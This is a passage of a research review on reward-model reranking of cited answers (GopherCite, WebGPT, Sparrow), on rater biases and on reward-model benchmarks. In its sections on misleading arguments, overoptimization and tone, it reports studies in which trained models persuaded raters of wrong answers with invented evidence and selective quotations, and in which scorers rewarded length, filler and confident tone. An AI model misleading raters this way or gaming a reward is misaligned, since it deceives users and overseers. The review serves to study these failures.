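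These figures include the benefit of choosing among web pages. When Menick and colleagues restricted the sources to Wikipedia, reranking raised the Natural Questions rate from 58.3% to 74.8%, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 30 on the open web. Some of the open-web gain may therefore come from rejecting answers based on poor pages, but the difference between the two gains is uncertain because the test used only 115 questions.

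Human-written material did not score much higher than the reranked system. On Natural Questions, raters gave both ticks to 83.5% of the dataset's own short answers, which were shown with the Wikipedia paragraphs its annotators had picked. The reranked system was close to the practical ceiling of this test, so the test could show little further improvement.

### Whether support or plausibility improved

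A combined rate could rise because answers became better supported or because they became more plausible. On Natural Questions, better support must explain most of the rise. The plausible rate was around 90%, so plausibility could have contributed at most about 10 of the 30 points. The other 20 or so must have come from a fall in the share of answers that raters found plausible but unsupported. This is the best evidence in either trial that reranking can replace answers like the depot fire at Marrow Bay with answers whose quotations support them, at least in the raters' judgment.

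Some of the comparison conditions show that raters paid attention to the evidence and did not tick "supported" just because an answer was right. Menick and colleagues paired the dataset's reference answers with sentences that no annotator had chosen. The answers received both ticks 3.5% of the time with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, and 51.3% with the sentence whose wording best matched the question and answer. The test did not include the harder case, in which a quotation supports all but one detail of an answer.

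On ELI5, the plausible rate was lower, and for the reinforcement-learned model it fell as the number of candidates grew, meaning that raters less often considered the chosen answers a reasonable reply to the question. One possible cause is that staying close to the quotation makes an answer safe, even when the quotation doesn't address the question. GopherCite's reply about strawberry seeds had this fault. Reinforcement learning had already pushed the model towards high-scoring answers, and reranking then selected the highest-scoring of those. For plausibility, which is only one component of quality, overoptimization may have begun at 64 candidates or fewer.

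Menick and colleagues tried several numbers of candidates on these same questions and reported the ones that did best, which were best-of-16 for ELI5 and best-of-64 for Natural Questions. Choosing them this way slightly inflates the results, another instance of the winner's curse. Fresh questions would probably give somewhat lower rates, though hardly low enough to erase gains of 20 to 30 points.

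### When preference and support came apart

Menick and colleagues also asked raters to choose between GopherCite's answers and human-written ones. Raters preferred the reranked supervised model's answers to the reference answer and paragraph 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and to well-sourced Reddit answers 41.7% of the time on ELI5.

The ELI5 comparison included weaker systems, so it can show how preference changes as more answers are supported and plausible. Gopher without fine-tuning, given only a few examples of the task, produced supported and plausible answers 20.7% of the time, and raters preferred its answers to Reddit's in 30.4% of comparisons. The reranked supervised model's rates were 57.9% and 41.7%, about 37 and 11 points higher.

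The change in what raters saw probably explains part of this. Menick and colleagues merged each claim and its quotation into one block of text and dropped the "supported" tick, so that the systems' answers would look like Reddit posts. The new instructions included the line "Convincing answers are better." Raters' choices often depended on an answer's structure rather than its content, and GopherCite's claims were shorter than the Reddit answers. Anyone who saw only these preference rates would have badly underestimated how much support had changed. In other circumstances, preference rates could hide a loss of support.

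### Reranking against reinforcement learning in GopherCite

Without reranking, the reinforcement-learned model did better than the supervised model on both datasets. With 64 candidates on Natural Questions, it did worse, scoring 74.8% against the supervised model's 80.0%. Menick and colleagues suggest two possible causes: its samples were less varied, and its training used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions. On ELI5, the reinforcement-learned model stayed ahead at every number of candidates.

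The reversal amounts to six questions out of 115, well within the margin of error. The reinforcement-learning model's 9-point lead on ELI5 is also only about 1.5 standard errors. Together with WebGPT's 68% against 58%, these results are fair evidence that reranking was the stronger of the two methods when each was used alone, but they are not enough to determine which model one should rerank.

### Declining to answer

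Choosing the best of 64 candidates does not help much if all 64 are poor, so GopherCite can also answer "I don't know" when the best score falls below a threshold. Menick and colleagues varied this threshold and measured both coverage, the share of questions the system still attempted, and the quality of the attempted answers. At 70% coverage, more than 90% of answers on Natural Questions were supported and plausible, up from 80%, and on ELI5 the rate rose from 67% to more than 80%. Thresholds on the language model's own probability for its answer worked less well.

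The system also gives up good answers when it declines questions, which these percentages do not show. On Natural Questions, attempting all 115 questions produced 92 good answers and 23 bad ones. At 70% coverage, the system attempts about 80 questions and produces roughly 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, so it avoids about 15 bad answers and gives up about 20 good ones. Declining 35 questions at random would have avoided only 7 bad answers, so the score does help identify them, but the tradeoff is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good. On ELI5, where more of the answers are bad, the system avoids about 23 bad answers and gives up about 13 good ones, which is worthwhile even if the harm and benefit are equal.

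Menick and colleagues point out that on Natural Questions the abstaining system beat the human-written answers, which scored 83.5%. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because the human answers covered every question. People would presumably also have done better if they could skip the questions they found hardest. The curves also come from the test questions themselves, whereas a deployed system needs its threshold set beforehand. On new questions, the same threshold may produce different coverage and a different rate of good answers.

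The threshold offers no protection, however, when the quoted source is itself wrong.

### Supported answers that were false

Both teams also tested their systems on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that some people get wrong because they hold false beliefs. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false and as informative if it tells the reader something relevant to the question. For example, the answer "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative.

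Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same GopherCite answers, each chosen as the best of 16 samples, in two ways. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations found 59.3% supported and plausible. Raters who saw the claims without the quotations, beside a list of known correct and incorrect answers, found only 22.2% truthful and informative.

Because both tests used the same answers, the two figures set a minimum for how many supported and plausible answers were false. Only 22.4% of the answers were truthful. Even if all of those were also supported and plausible, another 36.9% of the answers were supported and plausible but false. At least three in five of the answers that passed the support test were therefore false.

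GopherCite was no more truthful than Gopher, the model it was built on. Without search or quotations, 31.0% of Gopher's answers were truthful and 21.2% were both truthful and informative. GopherCite's truthful rate was lower, at 22.4%, entirely because it so rarely avoided a question. About 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's.

Many of the false answers took fiction, metaphor or satire literally. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest they noticed such problems and ticked the box anyway. Better instructions might prevent some of this, but Menick and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty. Few web pages deny that an energy drink makes people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has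 little to quote for the true answer. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because some pages debunk the 10% myth. Requiring a quotation favors claims that someone has written down, and reranking by support strengthens this effect.

TruthfulQA is designed to find such cases, so its rate of disagreement is not a good estimate for ordinary questions. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan asked Irving, a co-author of GopherCite, how many of the supported and plausible answers in the main tests were correct. Irving did not think the team had computed a good estimate, though he believed that supported but false answers were quite infrequent there. The 80% and 67% are therefore rates of perceived support, and the share of those answers that were true is unknown.

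WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA. Its best-of-64 system gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, ahead of GPT-3 but behind people. Nakano and colleagues cut answers off after 50 tokens, which left about 3% of them empty, and these counted as truthful. They attribute WebGPT's advantage over GPT-3 to its use of reliable sources, which both the search engine and the labelling instructions favored. GopherCite's raters, by contrast, had to treat every source as correct. This may help explain why WebGPT did so much better, but the systems also differed in their base models, search methods and answer formats. WebGPT could still make the same kind of mistake, as when it answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

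Neither set of results isolates the effect of reranking. GopherCite differs from plain Gopher in its search, fine-tuning and quotation format as well as in choosing among 16 candidates, and WebGPT differs from GPT-3 in just as many ways. WebGPT's results improved with model size, but Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created TruthfulQA, noted in 2022 that the number of samples also grew. The smallest WebGPT chose among 4 answers and the largest among 64. The largest needed about 3,700 times as much computation per question as the smallest, compared with about 230 times for GPT-3, and the extra factor of 16 comes from the increase in samples. Measuring the effect of reranking on truthfulness would require scoring a single answer and the chosen answer from the same model on the same questions.

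### Sparrow and the choice of whether to cite

DeepMind's next system, a dialogue agent called Sparrow, does include a separate test of reranking. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had Sparrow draw eight replies for each turn of a conversation. Four used no evidence, and each of the other four drew on a different search result. The system then ranked all eight by

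sigmoid(preference score − average preference score) × average probability of following the rules.

The first factor is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that raters would prefer the reply to one with an average score. The second is a geometric average of the outputs of a model trained to detect violations of rules, such as the rule against giving financial advice, so one near-certain violation sharply lowers the whole score.

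Glaese and colleagues asked raters to choose among a reply from the system under test and replies from two simpler systems, one that always searched and one that never did. The conversations began from 200 opening turns, half of them ELI5 questions. Raters preferred the system's reply more often with reranking for all three kinds of model tested: one that relied on a written prompt alone, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. This extends WebGPT's preference result to conversations, with only eight candidates to rerank.

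Raters judged 78% of the best system's cited replies to factual questions to be supported and plausible, compared with 61% for the prompted model that always searched. However, Sparrow can choose not to cite. If the four cited candidates have weak evidence, the reward model can pick an uncited reply, which the support rate excludes. The rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the evidence. Glaese and colleagues also report how often each model cited evidence, and comparing the models requires both figures.

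A reply could have good evidence and still break Sparrow's rules. Training did not reduce violations of the rule against medical advice, and Glaese and colleagues suspect this is partly because Sparrow often found convincing search results to support such advice.

### What trials of this size could miss

A trial with 115 or 121 questions can detect a gain of 20 points but not a modest loss. Suppose that support on Natural Questions had peaked at 80% with some smaller number of candidates and fallen to 75% with 64. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the same 90% confidence level, a trial would need about 860 questions for each number of candidates, or somewhat fewer if it used the same questions each time. The combined rate shows no visible decline, but this is weak evidence that support had not begun to fall.

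The choice of questions was also favorable. Menick and colleagues began with 307 from Natural Questions, but raters could skip questions, and only those for which raters had judged an answer from every model were kept. For ELI5, they used only questions whose top Reddit answer cited a link and was of moderate length, which they say made the questions better posed and easier to answer with support. Reranking may work less well on questions for which the web offers little usable evidence.

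The systems in these trials chose among at most 64 candidates. If 1 candidate in 1,000 were a polished fabrication like those in the earlier example, a system would choose one on about 6% of questions at n = 64, or seven out of 115, which is the same size as the margin of error on the 80% result. At n = 1,000, it would choose one on 63% of questions.

Raters in a larger trial of the same design would still apply the same standards as those behind the training data. Using new raters on ELI5 removed the quirks of particular people, but the new raters would probably repeat any mistake that most readers make when they see only a claim and a quotation. The measured gains in support show that the evidence satisfied more readers, but how often those readers were right depends on how well people judge cited answers.

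## What people prefer when they judge cited answers

People may prefer an unsupported answer because they did not check its evidence, because they lacked the time or material to check it, or because they cared more about something else. The remedy depends on the reason, which the vote alone does not show. More time does not help a rater who sees only a misleading extract, and neither more time nor a better extract will change the vote of someone who knowingly prefers the fuller answer.

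### Votes on search assistants

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from the public on a website for comparing chatbots. Between March and May 2025, visitors typed their own questions and read answers from two anonymous models, nearly always with web search. The answers contained clickable citations, and visitors could vote for either one, call a tie or reject both. The researchers kept about 24,000 conversations from 11,650 people, and about half of these included a vote.

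To estimate what voters preferred, Miroyan and colleagues added differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations, both on a normalized scale. If two models are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage corresponds to winning about 58% of votes for length and about 55% for citations.

They then examined whether the citations supported the answers. For roughly 800 conversations, they had a language model split each answer into claims and label each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

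This result is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Longer answers contain more claims and tend to have more citations of every kind, so some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may be a preference for length or coverage. The labels also had no category for partial support, and some of the citations labeled "irrelevant" came with claims that differed from the cited page so subtly that even a careful reader could miss the difference.

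Voters could have opened the links to check whether the sources supported the answers, but Miroyan and colleagues do not report how often they did. Many may have wanted something else from an answer. Only 19% of prompts asked for a single fact, while others asked for analysis, recommendations or instructions. The effect of citation count was largest for analysis, where a reader might reasonably want a wide range of sources. It was not significant for guidance such as debugging, perhaps because people can test the advice themselves. Voters also slightly disfavored answers that cited Wikipedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers, they found sensible reasons for this, such as an article being too broad or too old for a question about sports news.

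Accuracy on simple facts explains little of the difference in win rates between assistants. Miroyan and colleagues gave ten of the assistants 500 short questions with known answers, and all ten scored between 89% and 93%. Their win rates in the public votes ranged from 29% to 67%. The assistant with the lowest win rate, a small version of GPT-4o with search, answered 91.2% correctly, and the one with the highest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 90.6%. The public's own questions were often harder, so the assistants may have differed more in accuracy on those.

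In one experiment on the general chatbot site, voters compared Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search to the same model with web search and its inline citations hidden. Over 544 comparisons, the search version won 143, lost 156, and tied 245. Voters did prefer it on questions that asked for a fact, so information from the web can win votes without visible citations. But the experiment did not test the same answers with citations shown, so it cannot measure how many votes the citations would add.

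### How often deployed assistants support their claims

The effect of these habits on support depends partly on how often real answers contain faulty citations. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four generative search engines with 1,450 queries each (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). Annotators first rated how fluent and helpful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then judged whether the cited pages fully supported each sentence, and finally whether each citation supported its sentence. A citation that covered only part of a sentence counted as support only if the sentence's citations together covered all of it and none did so alone.

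| Product | Perceived usefulness | Sentences fully supported | Citations supporting their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

Liu and colleagues found that, on average across four products, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. They report a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and the share of citations that supported their sentence. That correlation can be reproduced from the four products' averages, so it is based on four data points, whose usefulness ratings differ by at most 0.28. Reranking depends on comparing answers to the same question, and the correlation does not show that the more useful-looking of two such answers tends to have worse citations.

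The annotators rated usefulness before checking the citations, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether they would have excused faults they had found. Liu and colleagues suggest that some products scored well on citations because they copied from their sources, even when the copied text did not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. Such an answer is supported but not plausible, and deserves a low usefulness rating. The annotators rated YouChat's answers the most useful, which is harder to justify because only about one sentence in nine had full support. Many of its sentences had no citation at all, which a reader could see without opening a page.

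Newer audits give very different rates. *DeepTRACE* (2025) covers search assistants and deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. It reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for the agents. Their own sources failed to support 74.6% of statements from YouChat's agent and 97.5% from Perplexity's. The audit also found that systems that listed many links often left many of them uncited, which can make an answer look better checked than it is.

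*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two other evaluations with higher figures. In DRBench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. In DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO grades by rubric, so its 65% may not be a share of citations. The other audits also differ in their tasks and products, so together they don't establish a single current rate of support. Even at 94%, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that don't support their claims.

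### Confident answers and missed errors

Observing deployed products cannot separate the effect of an answer's tone from the effect of its content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied tone directly by telling several language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. The tasks were summarizing news, describing products and giving instructions, and the answers had no citations. Crowdworkers, who did not see the instructions about tone, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. Hosking and colleagues also marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

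| Tone requested | Answers with a factual error, by crowdworkers | By the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They found errors in cautious answers at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at about a tenth of the researchers' rate.

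The 300 answers covered five writing styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so each rate in the last column comes from about 50 to 60 answers. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that tone affects how many errors people miss, because the gap between crowdworkers and researchers was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, a little over two standard errors. The researchers had designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

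The instructions told these raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but most probably did little of this. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read the prompt and both answers and look for seven types of error in each answer.

In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another rate the overall quality of the same answers by any standard they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt's content lowered it much less. The second group may have cared less about such errors or failed to notice them, and the scores don't show which.

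Raters also let their opinion of the whole answer affect their judgment of its parts. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer beside the wrong prompt, raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though its facts had not changed. Raters judging cited answers could likewise tick "supported" more readily for an answer they already like.

### Wrong answers with persuasive arguments

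In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters the source and a financial incentive to use it. In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

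Wen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training it with each of two reward models. The specialized reward model had learned from judgments of arguments about passages, and the general one from public votes on a chatbot site. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but raters' agreement with it rose by 6.0 points with the specialized reward model and 9.4 points with the general one. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters' acceptance of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialized reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. With the specialized reward model, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

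Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because raters used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so raters could not have checked all of it. After training, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. It also quoted fragments of the passage selectively. Requiring verbatim quotations, as GopherCite does, would prevent the invented evidence but not the selective quotation.

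It is disputed whether ordinary training produced this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They re-ran only that experiment, so properly conducted training may still mislead raters, but the increases of about 24 points are weak evidence that it does.

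The ratings from before this training do not depend on the disputed step. The model had then only learned to imitate arguments, and raters still accepted 41% to 47% of its wrong answers on these questions. People who are paid for correct judgments and can see the source can still miss many errors when the source is long and time is short.

### Whether quotations and training help raters

A short quotation gives people much less to read when they check a claim. GopherCite's raters rarely accepted a correct answer paired with a random sentence, whereas Search Arena's voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant evidence. Having the quotation beside the claim probably helped, but GopherCite also asked its raters directly whether the evidence supported the claim, while Search Arena asked only which answer was better. Either difference could explain much of the contrast.

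Quotations also leave out the surrounding text, as in the castle fire example. Wen and colleagues' raters had the whole passage but too little time to read it. GopherCite's raters had only a short quotation to read and could not see the rest of the page. Irrelevant evidence is easier to catch in a quotation, but raters may have no way to tell whether the quotation is selective.

To measure how much quotations help raters judge answers, a study would have to show the same answers to two groups, give only one group the quotations, and compare both groups' judgments with those of experts who had read the full sources. None of these studies did this. GopherCite's TruthfulQA test came closest, but its raters without quotations had an answer key and decided a different question.

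Training appears to make raters more consistent. Liu and colleagues had candidates read guidelines and judge five practice answers, gave each candidate individual feedback, and admitted only those who did well. Three annotators then judged each of 250 answers, and pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgment. WebGPT's labelers agreed on 73% of comparisons, and in Search Arena, three experts agreed with the original voters on 68% of 100 comparisons, not counting ties. But judging whether a page supports a sentence is a narrower task than judging which answer is better, so people might agree on it more often even without training.

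Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong, because they may overlook the same errors. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they consider good. Yet crowdworkers from the same recruitment site missed most of the factual errors in the later experiment. This matters for reward models because shared mistakes look like real preferences, whereas random disagreements tend to average out over thousands of comparisons.

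Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-paid raters, but they did not test this. They found that quality scores tracked errors more closely when raters had first looked for specific errors. Searching for errors may have changed the raters' opinion of the answer. But the same people marked the errors and scored the quality, so their overall impression of the answer could also have influenced both.

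### From a biased vote to a biased choice

A reward model that learned Search Arena's coefficients exactly, 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, and scored nothing else would reward both kinds almost equally. If the two counts varied independently and normally among the candidates for a question, the best of 64 would have about 1.7 standard deviations more supporting citations than average and 1.6 more irrelevant ones. If every candidate had the same total number of citations, each extra supporting citation would replace an irrelevant one, and the score would barely distinguish the candidates. If the model also scored something else, such as fluency, that could then easily decide the winner.

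Human votes show what a reward model could learn, but a particular model may not have learned these coefficients. It might not use citation counts, or its training data might include enough careful judgments to outweigh the habit. Even if it did learn them, reranking might not make the fault much worse, because the answers sampled for one question might hardly differ in tone or number of citations.

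Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that models trained on human preferences pick up raters' preferences for tone. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters scored equally highly. Cohere's Command model, which learned from preference scores by a different method, sounded less assertive at the same quality. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the training method may not be the cause. Command's result shows that raters can score an answer highly even if it doesn't sound especially confident. To find out what a particular reward model has learned, researchers have to use it to score pairs of answers that differ only in tone, or only in whether the evidence supports the claim.

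## Tests of reward models on paired answers

A tester can look for a reward model's weaknesses by giving it two answers to the same question, one known to be better, and checking which scores higher. In the Marrow Bay example, the unsupported answer about the buses scored 1.9 and the supported one 1.1, so the reward model would fail that pair. Testers usually report accuracy over hundreds of pairs, where random scoring would get 50%. Some tests use one good answer and three bad ones, so random scoring would get 25%, and an accuracy of 70% is much further above chance than it would be on pairs.

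How a test defines the "better" answer also matters. Some tests set a true answer against false ones and supply no documents, so the reward model can rely only on its training. Others supply documents and count the answer those documents support as better.

### Accurate and inaccurate answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 test items in six areas, including factuality. The 475 factuality questions come from real conversations with chatbots, and each has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. For example, an inaccurate answer to a question about the difference between Test and one-day cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Nine language models wrote the answers and were sometimes told to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four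 answers to each question. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which these two models disagreed.

LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge, had the best factuality score among the leading models, at 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the highest average over all six areas, scored 84.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, scored 67.4%. All three scores are far above the 25% expected from guessing, so reward models can tell many false answers from true ones without any sources.

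The figures probably overstate how good the reward models are, though. Dropping the disputed items likely removed some of the hardest questions. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models did worst when all the rejected answers contained ordinary mistakes rather than errors made on request. Reranking has to deal with ordinary mistakes, but a little over half of the final set includes errors made on request.

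Choosing a reward model by its average score can mean picking one that is worse at spotting false answers. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two collections of human and machine preferences, Tulu and Skywork. The best model trained on Tulu averaged 69.4% and scored 75.4% on factuality, while the best trained on Skywork averaged 70.5% but scored only 62.5% on factuality. Some of that factuality gap may be an artefact, because GPT-4o judged the Tulu pairs and also labelled the test.

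### When the wrong answer is better presented

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates accuracy from presentation, which the items in RewardBench 2 don't, by presenting every answer in three styles. For the factual part of the test, GPT-4o answered 183 general questions, and the researchers then induced it to put factual errors into copies of its answers. Human annotators checked that the originals were correct and that the copies contained the errors. GPT-4o also rewrote each answer as detailed plain text and as a short summary, while the original kept its headings and bullet points.

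Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per question. The styles match in three of them, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in another three, and the wrong answer does in the remaining three. Random guessing would score 50% in every case. The table gives accuracy on the factual questions for four of the models tested.

| Model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
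|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 93.3% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

When the styles match, the Skywork model picks the correct answer four times in five. When the wrong answer is more elaborate, it picks the wrong one about two times in three, and FsfairX does so four times in five. By contrast, SOLAR, a chat model whose own probabilities serve as the score, if anything leans slightly towards plainer answers. These scores date from October 2024, and the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 in 2025 is a successor to the one in the table.

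How much of this carries over to reranking depends on how much the candidates for one question differ in style. In RM-Bench, the short answers average 40 tokens and the elaborate wrong ones 406 to 489. Sixty-four samples from one model under one prompt will rarely vary tenfold in length, and GopherCite's format keeps them shorter still. The same-style column is therefore probably closer to reranking conditions, while the last column shows the risk for systems that mix short and long candidates. Length reflects content as well as style, because a longer answer usually contains more information, some of it useful.

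In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a reward model gave almost the same score to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat (4.48) and to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" (4.47). A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. Reranking picks the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead, so it would return the longer wrong answer.

### Tests that include the sources

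Neither of these tests gives the reward model a document, so they measure its preference for true answers but not for supported ones. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) puts the retrieved documents in the prompt, which gives the reward model more source text than GopherCite's, which received only the chosen quotation.

Jin and colleagues collected answers from 24 language models to questions from 18 datasets. Four commercial models rated each answer on several five-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They then formed 1,485 pairs of answers whose averages differed by between one and two points. The best of the 45 reward models they tested, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with the ratings on 78.3% of pairs.

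The scores vary a great deal by type of question:

- On sentence-level citations, the same model scored 68.1% and the best model 76.5%. GPT-4o scored 64.4%.
- On questions that the documents can't answer, where the better response is usually to abstain, the best models scored 84.8%, and GPT-4o-mini was close to chance at 51.8%.
- On questions where Jin and colleagues had planted a false document among the sources, the best score was also 84.8%.

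The citation ratings cover clarity and accuracy as well as whether the citations are correct and precise, so the rejected answer in a pair is the lower-rated one and may still be supported. The first result therefore does not show that reward models prefer an unsupported answer about a third of the time. The ratings are also imperfect. When a graduate-level annotator judged 50 pairs of each type, the correlation with the ratings was 0.78 for citations, so even an ideal reward model would miss some pairs.

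On questions with planted documents, the better answer is the true one, even though one of the documents supports a false answer. A reward model that gave credit for agreeing with any source would do badly. Nemotron-70B-Reward was among the best on these questions and on abstaining, yet scored only 58.2% on citations, so a high score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a high score on the others.

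ContextualJudgeBench (Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring support alone. It has 2,000 pairs, again with the documents in the prompt, and scores faithfulness to the documents separately from completeness, conciseness and appropriate refusal. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, ran 14 open models and several specialist reward models on its test questions and found they did only slightly better than chance.

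Part of that poor result may come from how Franzone and colleagues scored the 14 general models. These models have no separate output for a score, so the researchers added up the log-probability of every token in the answer. Each token makes the total more negative. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 20-token answer scores −10 and a 200-token answer scores −100, so the shorter answer wins almost regardless of its content. Most of the models did favor the shorter answer. A conventional reward model doesn't add up token log-probabilities, so the near-chance figure is weaker evidence about GopherCite's kind of scorer than it first seems.

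Franzone and colleagues also built their own test from 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. In half of the trials they placed the relevant passage among nine others, and in the rest they removed it and everything else on the same topic. Four language models answered from the passages provided, so the errors are ones that models make without being asked to. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers. When the relevant passage was present, fully supported answers ranked above partly supported ones, and correctness mattered only when two answers were equally supported. When it was missing, declining to answer ranked above any attempt.

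This rule would rank the Marrow Bay answers correctly. The main conclusion about track repairs is supported but the remark about buses isn't, so the answer that mentions buses counts as partly supported and ranks lower. Before any special training, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 61.8% on this test, where chance is 50%. With only 156 test pairs, that figure could easily be off by seven or eight points. The labels seem fairly stable, since three other language models would have kept most of the pairs in the same order, but the models could all be making the same mistake.

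### Changing one feature at a time

RM-Bench's answer styles change length, detail and formatting in only two steps, so the effects of all three on a reward model's scores can't be fully separated. A cleaner experiment is to change only one feature of an answer and score it again.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to edit answers. To test vagueness, it prompts the model to broaden an answer so that it touches on many aspects of the subject without enough detail on any of them. It also prompts for the reverse, a concrete answer of about the same length that goes deeper into the most relevant aspect. For jargon, the reverse edit replaces technical terms with everyday language. Keeping the length steady helps because a reward model's preference for long answers could otherwise be mistaken for a preference for vague ones. Editing in both directions also helps because any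 habits of the editing model then appear in both versions.

It's hard to change how vague an answer is without changing whether its evidence supports it. The same quotation can support both "The line closed under financial pressure" and the more specific "The line closed because track repairs had become too expensive". But if an editor makes a vague answer more concrete by adding a date or a cause that the quotation lacks, a reward model that scores the vague version higher is right about support, although the experiment would record a bias toward vagueness. For answers with evidence, someone would have to check the support again after every edit.

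Stated confidence is easier to change on its own, because it can be a number attached to an otherwise identical answer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models used in reinforcement learning favor high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. This fits the earlier finding that people overlook more errors in assertive answers, though a reward model could react to a confidence number but not to an assertive tone, or vice versa. The paper tries two remedies. One includes confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that it learns to link high confidence with good answers. The other adjusts rewards while the language model is training, which would not help a system that only reranks.

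Scores designed to measure factual accuracy can have such problems too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several and found that most of them rewarded length, format or brevity instead of accuracy. One reward went up with the number of filler claims in an answer, because its term for accuracy outweighed its term for relevance. Another relied on looking up Wikipedia pages by title to check facts, but ordinary questions don't come with a title. Two of the rewards rated a rival method's answers above those of the untrained model, although the rival method did not beat that model on any of the benchmarks. The filler result shows the same fault as GopherCite's strawberry answer, on a larger scale, since a statement can pass a fact check and still be no use to the person who asked.

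### Training on constructed pairs

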